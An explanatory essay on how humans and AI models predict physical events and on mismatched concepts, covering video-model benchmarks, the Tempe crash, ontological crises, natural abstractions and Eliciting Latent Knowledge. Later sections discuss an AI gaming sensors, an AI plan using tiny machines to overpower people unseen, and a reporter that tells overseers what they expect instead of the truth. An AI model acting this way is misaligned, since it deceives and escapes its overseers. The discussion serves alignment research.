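People sometimes judge that a ball is more likely to bounce off a wall and land in a bucket than to land in the bucket at all. Psychologists call this error a conjunction fallacy, and *Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning* (2019) demonstrates it in physical judgements. People who judge by counting runs of a mental simulation should never make this error, because every run in which the ball does both is also a run in which it lands in the bucket. In the paper's other experiments, people routinely lost track of which object was which and often reversed the order of events in their predictions. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues set out three commitments that any simulation theory has to make, and argue that these make the theory less plausible.

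Bass and colleagues replied that people may simulate only the part of a scene that a question brings to mind. Their 60 participants watched the first 0.6 seconds of short animations in which a sphere falls towards a field of grass with a hole in it while a cannonball flies towards the sphere. One question was how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Another was how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. The second question does not mention the cannonball, so some people may leave it out of their simulation.

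Let h be the probability of a hit, g₁ the probability that the sphere lands on the grass after a hit, g₀ the same probability without a hit, and s the probability that someone simulates the cannonball when the question does not mention it. In the model of Bass and colleagues, a judgement about the grass alone starts from g₀, and the cannonball's effect counts only with weight s:

grass alone = g₀ + s · h · (g₁ − g₀)

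hit, then grass = h · g₁.

Suppose the sphere is above the hole, a hit is 90% likely, a hit sphere lands on the grass 80% of the time, and an untouched one does so 5% of the time. The probability that the sphere is hit and lands on the grass is then 0.72. Someone who always simulates the cannonball judges the probability of landing on the grass, hit or not, to be 0.725, which is slightly higher, as it should be. With s = 0.87, the value that best fitted the data, that judgement falls to about 0.64, and the combination wrongly seems more likely.

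Averaged over all 15 scenes, participants rated the combination 5.9 points lower than the grass alone, so there was no general fallacy. In the four scenes most like those in which Ludwin-Peery and colleagues had found the fallacy, participants rated the combination 9.0 points higher. Across the scenes, the model's predictions of this difference correlated with people's judgements at 0.91.

This is good evidence that people sometimes leave the cannonball out, but weaker evidence that they simulate. Bass and colleagues took h, g₁ and g₀ from the participants' ratings, so people who made those ratings using rules of thumb would show the same pattern. Leaving objects out also does not obviously explain why people reverse the order of events.

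How accurately people predict also depends on the form of the task. *Tangled Physics*, a paper on how badly people reason about knots, describes an older experiment in which people drew the path of a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum and made striking errors. People were much more accurate when later researchers animated the pendulum and had them move a cup to catch the weight. The same person may therefore predict well when acting and badly when explaining, so it is hard to identify a single "human prediction".

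### Predicting frames and predicting representations

Most machines that predict video learn from the video itself. A next-frame predictor receives some frames and produces the pixels of the next one, and training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. To predict further ahead, the model adds its predicted frame to the input and repeats the process. Other video generators produce all the frames of a clip at once.

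In latent prediction, an encoder turns a video into lists of numbers, and a predictor estimates those numbers, rather than pixels, for the hidden or future part. The network does not have to predict every hair on a cat, which would be impossible and mostly useless. But what the encoder keeps depends on training, and it may drop a detail that matters to the cat's owner.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 to tell whether a clip was physically possible or showed, for example, an object vanishing. The probes were close to chance in the early layers, but their accuracy jumped to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. V-JEPA 2 spread an object's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, which hardly overlapped with the ones that separated possible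 clips from impossible ones. A physics engine, by contrast, uses a single variable for direction of motion in every calculation.

Researchers often treat a latent predictor's error as a measure of physical surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, using clips of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, one clip showed the sphere stopping at that height and another showed it falling further, though only the platform could stop it. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so with the platform, the impossible event produced the lower error. A single error threshold, chosen on separate scenes, wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip of the sphere landing on the platform. As with Othello-GPT and Pythia, finding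 information in a network does not show that a particular output depends on it.

### How errors accumulate

Even a very accurate predictor can fail over many steps. If each step is right with probability 0.99, errors are independent and one error spoils the rest, the chance of a correct prediction after 50 steps is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If each step of a prediction has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that 200 steps are all correct is 0.13. Real errors are rarely independent. Some cancel out, but an error can also put the model in a situation unlike any in its training, where the next error is more likely. This happened to the network trained on Manhattan taxi routes, where a few forced detours made many of its routes invalid. New observations help because they replace the predicted state with a measured one. For example, a machine that receives a new video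 frame of a cat every minute doesn't need to predict the cat's movements for the whole afternoon from the frame at noon.

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far generated videos drift from the correct ones. It divided the area where objects in the two videos overlapped by the total area they covered, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. One version of Nvidia's Cosmos model scored 0.45 over 33 frames and 0.26 over 121. Errors that accumulate from frame to frame may not account for the whole drop, because an object that starts at the wrong speed also moves further from its correct place with every frame.

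Such speed errors were common. The models usually made objects fall in a straight line or along a parabola, but with the wrong acceleration. For objects in free fall in real videos, Cosmos 2.5 produced an average acceleration of 4.8 m/s² instead of 9.8, with large variation between videos. At that rate, the biscuit box would take 0.65 seconds to fall one metre rather than 0.45, so a robot that relied on the prediction would reach out too late. The video might still look fine to a person. Cosmos has newer versions than those in the study.

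### The Flip Test

A convincing video can also show the wrong outcome. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this error with pairs of nearly identical pictures that lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a 20 cm cube sits at the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge in the first picture, so the cube stays, and 2.9 cm beyond the edge in the second, so it falls. A model that shows a realistic fall for both pictures would do well if researchers judged each video separately, but it gets the pair wrong.

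Half of the 300 pairs came from a physics simulator, and the other half showed everyday scenes such as ring tosses and poured water, mostly in edited photographs or synthetic images. Each of 11 video models received the first frame and a text naming the possible outcomes. Two vision-language models then labeled what happened in each generated video, and a video counted as correct only if both labels matched the true outcome.

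The best video model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the everyday pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Random guessing would solve 25%, but a model can score lower because it always fails a pair when it shows the same outcome for both pictures. Among clearly judged videos, this happened in 72% of everyday pairs and 89% of simulated ones. Any disagreement between the judges also counted against the model.

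A second test does not depend on this baseline. The researchers placed the object at four equally spaced positions, −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ from the tipping point, so that only the middle step changes the outcome. They then calculated

selective sensitivity = share of changed predictions at the middle step − share at the outer steps.

The video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and no score was clearly different from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words, changed its prediction at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, which gave it a score of 0.46.

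In the strictest test, the object moved through 30 positions. The three video models showed it tipping about equally often on both sides of the tipping point. Two vision-language models produced S-shaped curves, but these rose too early. A noisy simulation would produce an S-shaped curve, as with the biscuit box, but so would any method that measures the overhang imprecisely. The shape alone therefore does not show that these models simulate.

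To find out why the models fail, Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt. The best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so the models can often draw the right outcome but do not predict it. Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words, solved 87.3% of the everyday pairs. When it could write code to measure the picture, it solved 93.3%, and its accuracy on the 30-position test rose from 74.2% to over 99%. Adding a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions.

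They conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the present state from the picture. The results show that the picture contains the necessary information and that another system can extract it, but not where a video model loses it. The model may never compute the overhang, or it may compute it but not use it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require probes and edits like those in the Othello studies.

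Gao and colleagues had found almost the opposite with models from around 2024, which predicted poorly even in scenes that they had described correctly. The two results are compatible, because a model can describe a scene correctly without knowing an overhang to the nearest centimetre. Luo and colleagues also chose tasks in which a single quantity decides the outcome, so the agent needed little physics once it had measured that quantity. Knowing the rule for what happens next could matter more in scenes with several interacting objects.

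### Familiar physics and the scene at hand

Vision-language models did much better than video models in the Flip Test, but they can also predict what usually happens instead of what the present scene implies. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) separated these two kinds of prediction by changing the laws of physics in simulated videos. For example, gravity might point upwards, or moving objects might curve sideways. The models were asked which physical factor had changed and chose from four answers, one of which was always that nothing had.

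Without frames from the altered videos, Qwen3.8-27B answered that the physics was normal 95% of the time. With frames, it still gave that answer 64% of the time, and only 21% of its answers were correct, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "normal" 44% of the time without frames and 10% with them, and 59% of its answers with frames were correct. Reliance on familiar physics therefore varies greatly between models, though part of the difference may come from the set-up, because Sol could write up to 16,000 tokens and Qwen only 256. The models saw only 12 frames per video.

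Sol was better at recognising a change in physics than at judging its size. In another task, it had to decide whether a third video had the same altered physics as two others. It recognised 86% of the matching videos, but when the third video had the same kind of change in a different amount, it rejected only 32%. This is a serious weakness for prediction, because the size of the change determines where an object will be.

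Training on a physical task does not necessarily teach a rule that carries over to similar tasks. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on block towers. In one task, it had to estimate how far to move a block lying beside the tower to line it up with the centre. After training by trial and error, it scored 19.998 out of 20. When they tested it on moving a misplaced top block towards the centre, it scored 0.04. Training on examples of correct answers did not help with this transfer either. A much larger model might do better, but a near-perfect score on one task can reveal little about what a model will predict in a slightly different scene.

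### Where machines predict better than people

Machines have a clear advantage when they have accurate measurements and a known law. Kelvin's tide predictor could already predict tides, which nobody can do by imagining the sea. In the cannonball study, the physics engine that generated the animations could compute every outcome from the exact positions and speeds, which participants had to estimate by eye.

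In the Flip Test, the agent that wrote code to extract the positions from a picture was right 94% of the time at the positions closest to the tipping point. The same model was right 38% of the time in these cases when it answered directly. Luo and colleagues did not test people, who would probably also find these cases very hard. But the agent typically took about ten minutes per picture, whereas a person needs only a glance.

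Machines can also use more observations than a person could remember. The orbit network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, although it did not generalise according to Newton's laws. The machine in the cat example learned from its recordings that the cat goes to the kitchen at noon, which an owner who is always at work then may never have noticed. The machine loses this advantage when the pattern changes. If the owner moves the food bowl, the machine's predictions will be wrong until it has new recordings.

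### The Tempe crash

An automated car has only fractions of a second to make a prediction, so it cannot wait for more data when someone does something unusual. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the system's predictions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

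The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the goals associated with the object's category. It expected vehicles and bicycles, for instance, to continue along their lane. Objects in the category "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's category changed, the system stopped using that object's earlier positions. The table gives the categories based on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

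| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

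Each time the system changed the woman's category, it discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so it treated her as stationary. When a category lasted long enough for the system to use her movement, it also assumed the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 1.4 metres sideways between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before the impact. Continuing that line would have taken her almost six metres further by the time the car arrived, so a crude predictor with no categories could have anticipated the danger. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed.

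The system had a category for pedestrians, but its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The sensors supplied the evidence, but the system's categories did not fit what she was doing. Because its dynamics, P′, depended on those categories, this perception gap became a simulation gap. A person watching the road might also have been unsure at first whether the shape was a cyclist or someone on foot, but would have been very unlikely to conclude, with each change of mind, that it had stopped moving.

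The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. The first audible warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The Safety Board attributed this to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Her behaviour suggests that she was relying on the car to handle whatever appeared on the road, although it was designed to need her intervention in situations it could not handle. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

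## Concepts that one side has and the other lacks

Uber's system at least had a category for pedestrians, but two models can differ more deeply. In an ontology mismatch, they divide the world into different basic things and kinds, so a concept in one has no simple counterpart in the other. For example, the machine that represents the living room as patches of surface has no element for the cat, and the owner has no concept for most of the patterns the machine tracks.

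A missing word can look like a missing concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the Dutch *gezelligheid*. English has no single word for it, but a short description (warmth and cosiness, sometimes among friends) conveys most of the meaning. A false belief also differs from a missing concept. An owner who thinks the cat is behind the sofa when it has left the room is wrong about one cat, and can find out by looking. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how advanced AI might represent the world, similarly distinguishes coming to believe that a dog called Fido exists, which adds one entity to a model, from concluding that there are no such things as dogs, which changes the kinds of things the model contains.

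An ontology mismatch is harder to repair, because any definition has to use concepts that the listener already has. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) compares two ways of explaining the word "horse". A one-line dictionary entry is enough for a Chinese speaker, but people from a culture that had never seen horses would need a description of the animal's anatomy and behaviour and a contrast with other animals. The effort needed to convey a concept therefore depends on how much experience the two sides share and whether they have already sorted that experience in similar ways.

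### Goals stated in an outdated model

A missing concept causes particular trouble when someone has stated a goal in terms of it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose programmers write its utility function for a model they understand. The function assigns each state in that model a number for how desirable it is. If the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the function is not defined for them, which De Blanc called an ontological crisis. For example, the programmers might tell an agent that knows classical physics to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms may not be among the model's basic objects.

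The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal by sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because readings are only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may learn to manipulate them. For example, a machine whose goal was "the camera shows a cat" could achieve it by putting a photograph of a cat in front of the camera.

De Blanc's alternative was a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, much like the correspondence c from the machine's states to the person's. If U is the old utility function, a new state s is worth U(φ(s)). The map should preserve how the world works. Let T₀ and T₁ be the rules by which an action changes the state in the old and new models, and let φ⁻¹ be an approximate translation back from old to new. Then, for every action,

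φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁.

Read from right to left, the formula describes translating a state of the new model into the old model, predicting the result of the action there, and translating that result back. The outcome should be close to the new model's direct prediction. De Blanc required the same in the opposite direction, and also required a state and its translation to produce similar sensor readings.

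In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program, in the best of ten runs, found this translation:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
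| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

Only the fifth cell gets a utility of 1, so the agent still goes to the right end. But suppose the goal had been to stand in the old cell 3. The same translation gives new cell 3 a utility of about 0.5 and new cell 4 a utility of 1. That is correct if the programmers meant "next to the right end" but not if they meant "third from the left". In the four-cell model both descriptions referred to the same cell, so the programmers had no reason to choose between them, and we cannot infer from the structure of the corridors which one they would have chosen.

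De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and unchanged sensors and actions, and it becomes impractical for large models. The two corridors are also almost the same, unlike classical and quantum physics.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc's programmers could inspect the old model, but nobody can inspect the model in a person's head. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values depend on that model. People care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe, such as trees, cats or the happiness of other people. They care about the true state of these things, not their own estimate of it. A cat's owner wants the cat to be safe, which is different from wanting to believe that it is safe. Yet "cat" and "safe" are variables in the owner's model, and such variables may correspond to nothing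 outside it, as when someone sincerely cares about the happiness of ghosts.

Wentworth asks which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. A machine meant to help a person may predict poorly if it uses that person's model, but the things the person values may not be defined in the machine's own model.

Asking people for their preferences does not solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. The person ranks worlds low if their pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that never reached the news. The AI may then conclude that people mainly want such killings kept out of the news. If the AI instead asks the person to rank its possible actions, the person has to predict their results, and may lack a concept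 for an action, as a premodern thinker lacked one for genetic engineering. Observing people's choices can also fail, because a person can care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, and those choices don't show how much the person cares.

In this argument, a person is an ideal agent who maximises expected utility. Real people aren't like this, and their values are less consistent, so the simplification probably makes the problem look easier than it is. But ghosts are an extreme example. Most of what people care about involves other people, animals and homes, and a rough match for those concepts might be enough. Whether a machine is likely to have even a rough match is partly an empirical question.

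### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, humans and machines should share many concepts. *The Pragmascope Idea* divides the hypothesis into three claims: distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a small amount of summary information, many kinds of mind learn to use these summaries, and the summaries match concepts that people recognise.

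Temperature is the standard example. In a closed container of gas, measuring any small region gives a good estimate of the temperature everywhere else. Given the temperature, the exact positions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region. These two properties satisfy both conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem.

They also suggest why different minds would arrive at such a concept. It is the smallest summary that still captures everything the parts share, so a system with limited capacity benefits from keeping it and dropping the rest. It is also the largest summary that each part provides on its own, so it is useful when some inputs are missing or unreliable. These are reasons to expect convergence, but they don't prove that training will produce it.

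Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error-tolerant version of their theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The majority result, heads or tails, is usually the same in both. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. So any set of hidden variables that fully explains what the batches have in common must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

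AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts corresponded closely to representations that its network had developed. This supports the hypothesis, but AlphaZero had the same pieces, rules and aim as human players. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that nobody would think of a pawn without first having the game, so agreement about such concepts may require a shared purpose. The essay expects theoretical concepts to diverge in advanced AI and everyday concepts such as "dog" to remain similar, just as people have replaced their basic physics since the ancient Greeks but kept their idea of a dog.

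*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises work on the hypothesis for relying on a few convenient examples, such as gases, dogs and trees. It proposes a list that runs from balls, and one particular ball called Bluey, to monogamy and consciousness. Readers' comments on it add difficult cases. Stools, office chairs and aeroplane seats seem to have little in common except that one person can sit on them. A machine needs this category to predict where visitors will sit, but not to predict how light falls in the room. "Honesty" may be an even harder case. Putting out poisoned bait deceives ants, but few people would call it dishonest, perhaps because people do not regard ants as partners in communication. The commenter who raised this example worries that a superintelligent AI could regard people in the same way.

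These cases matter more for the pointers problem than temperature does, because people's values involve honesty far more often than the state of a gas. According to *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, at least one version of the hypothesis would be refuted if fluid flow had a natural structure that fit none of the types of meaning found in language, such as those of nouns, verbs and short phrases. The comparisons of vision and language models give the hypothesis only partial support, since those networks agreed on broad categories but much less on details. Even if a machine has a counterpart to "cat", someone still has to find it among everything else the machine represents.

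### What the translation leaves out

Conversely, the machine may have a concept that people lack, which is a concern even if c, the translation from the machine's states to the owner's, is perfect. Suppose the machine's model includes bacteria and the owner's does not. The translation then discards all information about which bacteria live where, so in the owner's model the cat sometimes falls ill for no apparent reason.

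In a thought experiment from AI alignment, an AI proposes a plan that involves building tiny machines of a kind that no person has a concept for. Translated into human terms, the first part of the plan looks fine, and people seem to be in control. In fact, the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from the machines are controlling events.

The usual reply is that things people cannot understand matter only through consequences that they can understand. This is where it helps that a state in W or W′ is a whole course of events. Say the machine gives a 90% probability that the sleeping cat has an infection, in which case it will be visibly ill by Thursday with probability 0.8, compared with 0.02 for a healthy cat. If c translates only the events up to now, the result is "the cat is asleep". An owner who then relies on their own expectations will put the risk of illness at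 perhaps 2%. If c translates the whole course of events, the probability of an ill cat on Thursday is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.72.

The owner gets the warning without ever having the concept of an infection.

The reply assumes that every serious harm has effects that people can describe. This is plausible for illness or loss of control. It is less obvious if the tiny machines change how people think, for example by slightly biasing brain events that everyone regards as random, so that people gradually decide to make more paperclips. Even this effect can be described in human terms, as "these random events all favour paperclips". But people might not notice the pattern, and those whose thinking has changed may be content with the result, so the machine would have to point out the pattern early.

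It would also have to look far enough ahead, since a machine that predicts only the next few weeks could miss a harm that takes decades. Defenders of the reply answer that an AI which uses tiny machines to bring about a distant result must have reasoned about that result in some way, so people can ask about it. This is a good answer for deliberate harm, but it does not cover side effects that no one foresaw, though these come from ignorance and would exist even if both sides had the same concepts. The case is harder when the planning takes place inside the computers made of tiny machines. Defenders answer that the AI must then be either reasoning about what those computers will do or simulating them, and that people could translate the knowledge from there. That assumes people can extract knowledge from a simulation, which is a large part of what is in doubt.

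People also need to be able to act on what they learn. In the reply, they stay safe and keep their options open until they understand the tiny machines for themselves. For this, they need AI help about as capable as whatever threatens them, and the harm must not become irreversible before then. Finally, the machine has to answer by translating its own model. If it has instead learned to give the answers that people would give after watching the video, it won't warn them about Thursday.

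So the reply makes a missing concept less alarming, provided the machine can make long-range predictions and report them truthfully. Restricting the machine to human concepts would remove this protection. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes that people decide which lasting objects a scene contains, while the machine infers the events that involve them. This would keep the machine reasoning about things people care about, but people could not list objects they had never thought of, such as tiny machines.

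### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Another option is to give people the missing concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with some of the world's best chess players. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so they could look for these directions without human labels by comparing the continuation it preferred with inferior ones. They searched for a vector, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose dot product with the network's activity was higher at each step of the preferred continuation. Such a vector might represent something the plan was meant to increase, such as control of the board. For plans that avoid something, they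 searched for a vector whose dot product was lower instead.

The researchers searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and human games spanned 7,857. The researchers also focused on positions where two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve ideas the network had learned late.

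Most of the vectors were of no use, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that it had learned something specific. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct a vector more accurately from the activity in AlphaZero's games than from that in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors.

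Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
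|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which later allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but combining it with this kind of sacrifice goes against what players normally learn.

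The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging, but the concepts may not have caused it. The test on earlier versions of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions, but the test on grandmasters did not. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves, although Schut and colleagues argue that players at this level do that anyway. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since each concept had only four puzzles before the grandmasters saw the solutions and about four after. A second group that studied equally surprising positions without a common concept would help settle this.

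Chess is also an easy case because both sides recognise the same pieces, squares and legal moves. The grandmasters had to learn new patterns among familiar objects, whereas the tiny machines would themselves be new objects. Hu's example of the horse suggests that teaching by examples becomes much harder when the learner has no experience to build on.

### New words for people and machines

The grandmasters learned the concepts without words for them, which would make it harder to discuss the concepts or ask AlphaZero to use one. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new words for this. A good word leaves out enough detail to be useful in many situations but keeps enough to be informative, and it can combine with other words. A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as a human one. For example, OpenAI found a unit that tracked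 whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to overlook how the machine's version of sentiment might differ from the human one.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing vocabulary is sufficient because a long enough description can convey any new concept. They largely accept this, but reply that communication would be very clumsy if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. That is a good argument for new words where a description already works, as with *gezelligheid*, but not for the claim that a word alone can convey a concept when no description does. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once machines surpass people, since people will then lack the concepts behind the machines' abilities.

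The researchers tested the idea by adding new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small open language model. They trained only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. The rest of the model was unchanged, so Gemma behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent. One of the words stood for diversity. When Gemma was asked to guess a secret number from 1 to 9 without this word in the prompt, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and its chance of finding the number was about 20% after 100 guesses. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten. Gemma's guesses were much more varied when the prompt included the new word.

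Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. For each of seven concepts, they collected 2,100 training examples in which a question ended with a request for an answer of the new kind and the response had the intended property. They scored the result as

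gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score).

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word shortened Gemma's answers to an average of about two sentences, closing 98% of this gap.

The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant. To check its replies, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or synonym and measured whether it had the same effect.

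| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well for everything except long text. The descriptions often worked too, although Gemma had never trained on descriptions of the words. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire. It could have picked up on the style of those replies as well as their content. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma used the word more often in its replies.

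New words can also work in combination. The researchers trained three together: one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. The last is closer to a machine's concept than anything in the table. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers alone, examples worked better, with a success rate of 92% against 74% for the new word.

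Some of Gemma's synonyms worked only for machines. It gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. A person who read that the new word meant "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it meant brevity. A description can therefore pass the researchers' test, which measures its effect on a model, and still mislead people.

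People had chosen all seven concepts in the table and already understood them. The earlier paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim includes a small experiment in the other direction, with a word for the kind of answer Gemma rates as good. Gemma gave its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for extremely "good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the reverse. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to provide one, which fits its tendency to give refusals low scores. These results tell a user something about how Gemma scores answers. But the researchers did not test whether people who had learned the word could predict which new answers Gemma would rate highly, a test comparable to the one Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters with new puzzles.

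## Truthful answers across two different models

A machine that has the concept "cat" and correctly represents where the cat is may still give the owner a wrong answer. The owner can check its answers only against what the owner can find out. Training may therefore teach the machine to say what the owner would conclude from the video, even when its own model implies something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. The problem is known by the paper's title, or ELK for short.

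Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a security camera will show, and people judge the plan by the predicted video. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor has to represent the fake or the picture in some way, so it already contains the information people need. The problem is therefore how to train a reporter, a second output that would use the predictor's internal activity to answer questions in ordinary language.

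"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not define knowledge, but it lists signs of it. An important sign is that some feature of the machine's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and improves the machine's predictions. Researchers tested for something similar when they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

### Two ways to answer a question

In the notation for the two models, a reporter could compute either of these functions:

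HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer gives the conclusion a person draws from the recording ω, and IntendedAnswer uses c to translate the machine's own conclusion. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that computes HumanAnswer a human simulator and one that computes IntendedAnswer a direct translator.

Suppose the camera shows the cat asleep on the rug. Either the cat is there, or somebody is playing a recording to the camera while the room is empty. Both models start with a weight of 0.5 for the real cat and 0.001 for the recording. The remaining 0.499 belongs to events that would look different on camera. The owner's probability that the cat is there is

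0.5 / (0.5 + 0.001) ≈ 99.8%.

The machine has also learned that recordings always leave a faint trace in the pixels, while real scenes leave it only once in 10,000 times. The trace is present, so the machine's probability is

(0.5 × 0.0001) / (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 5%.

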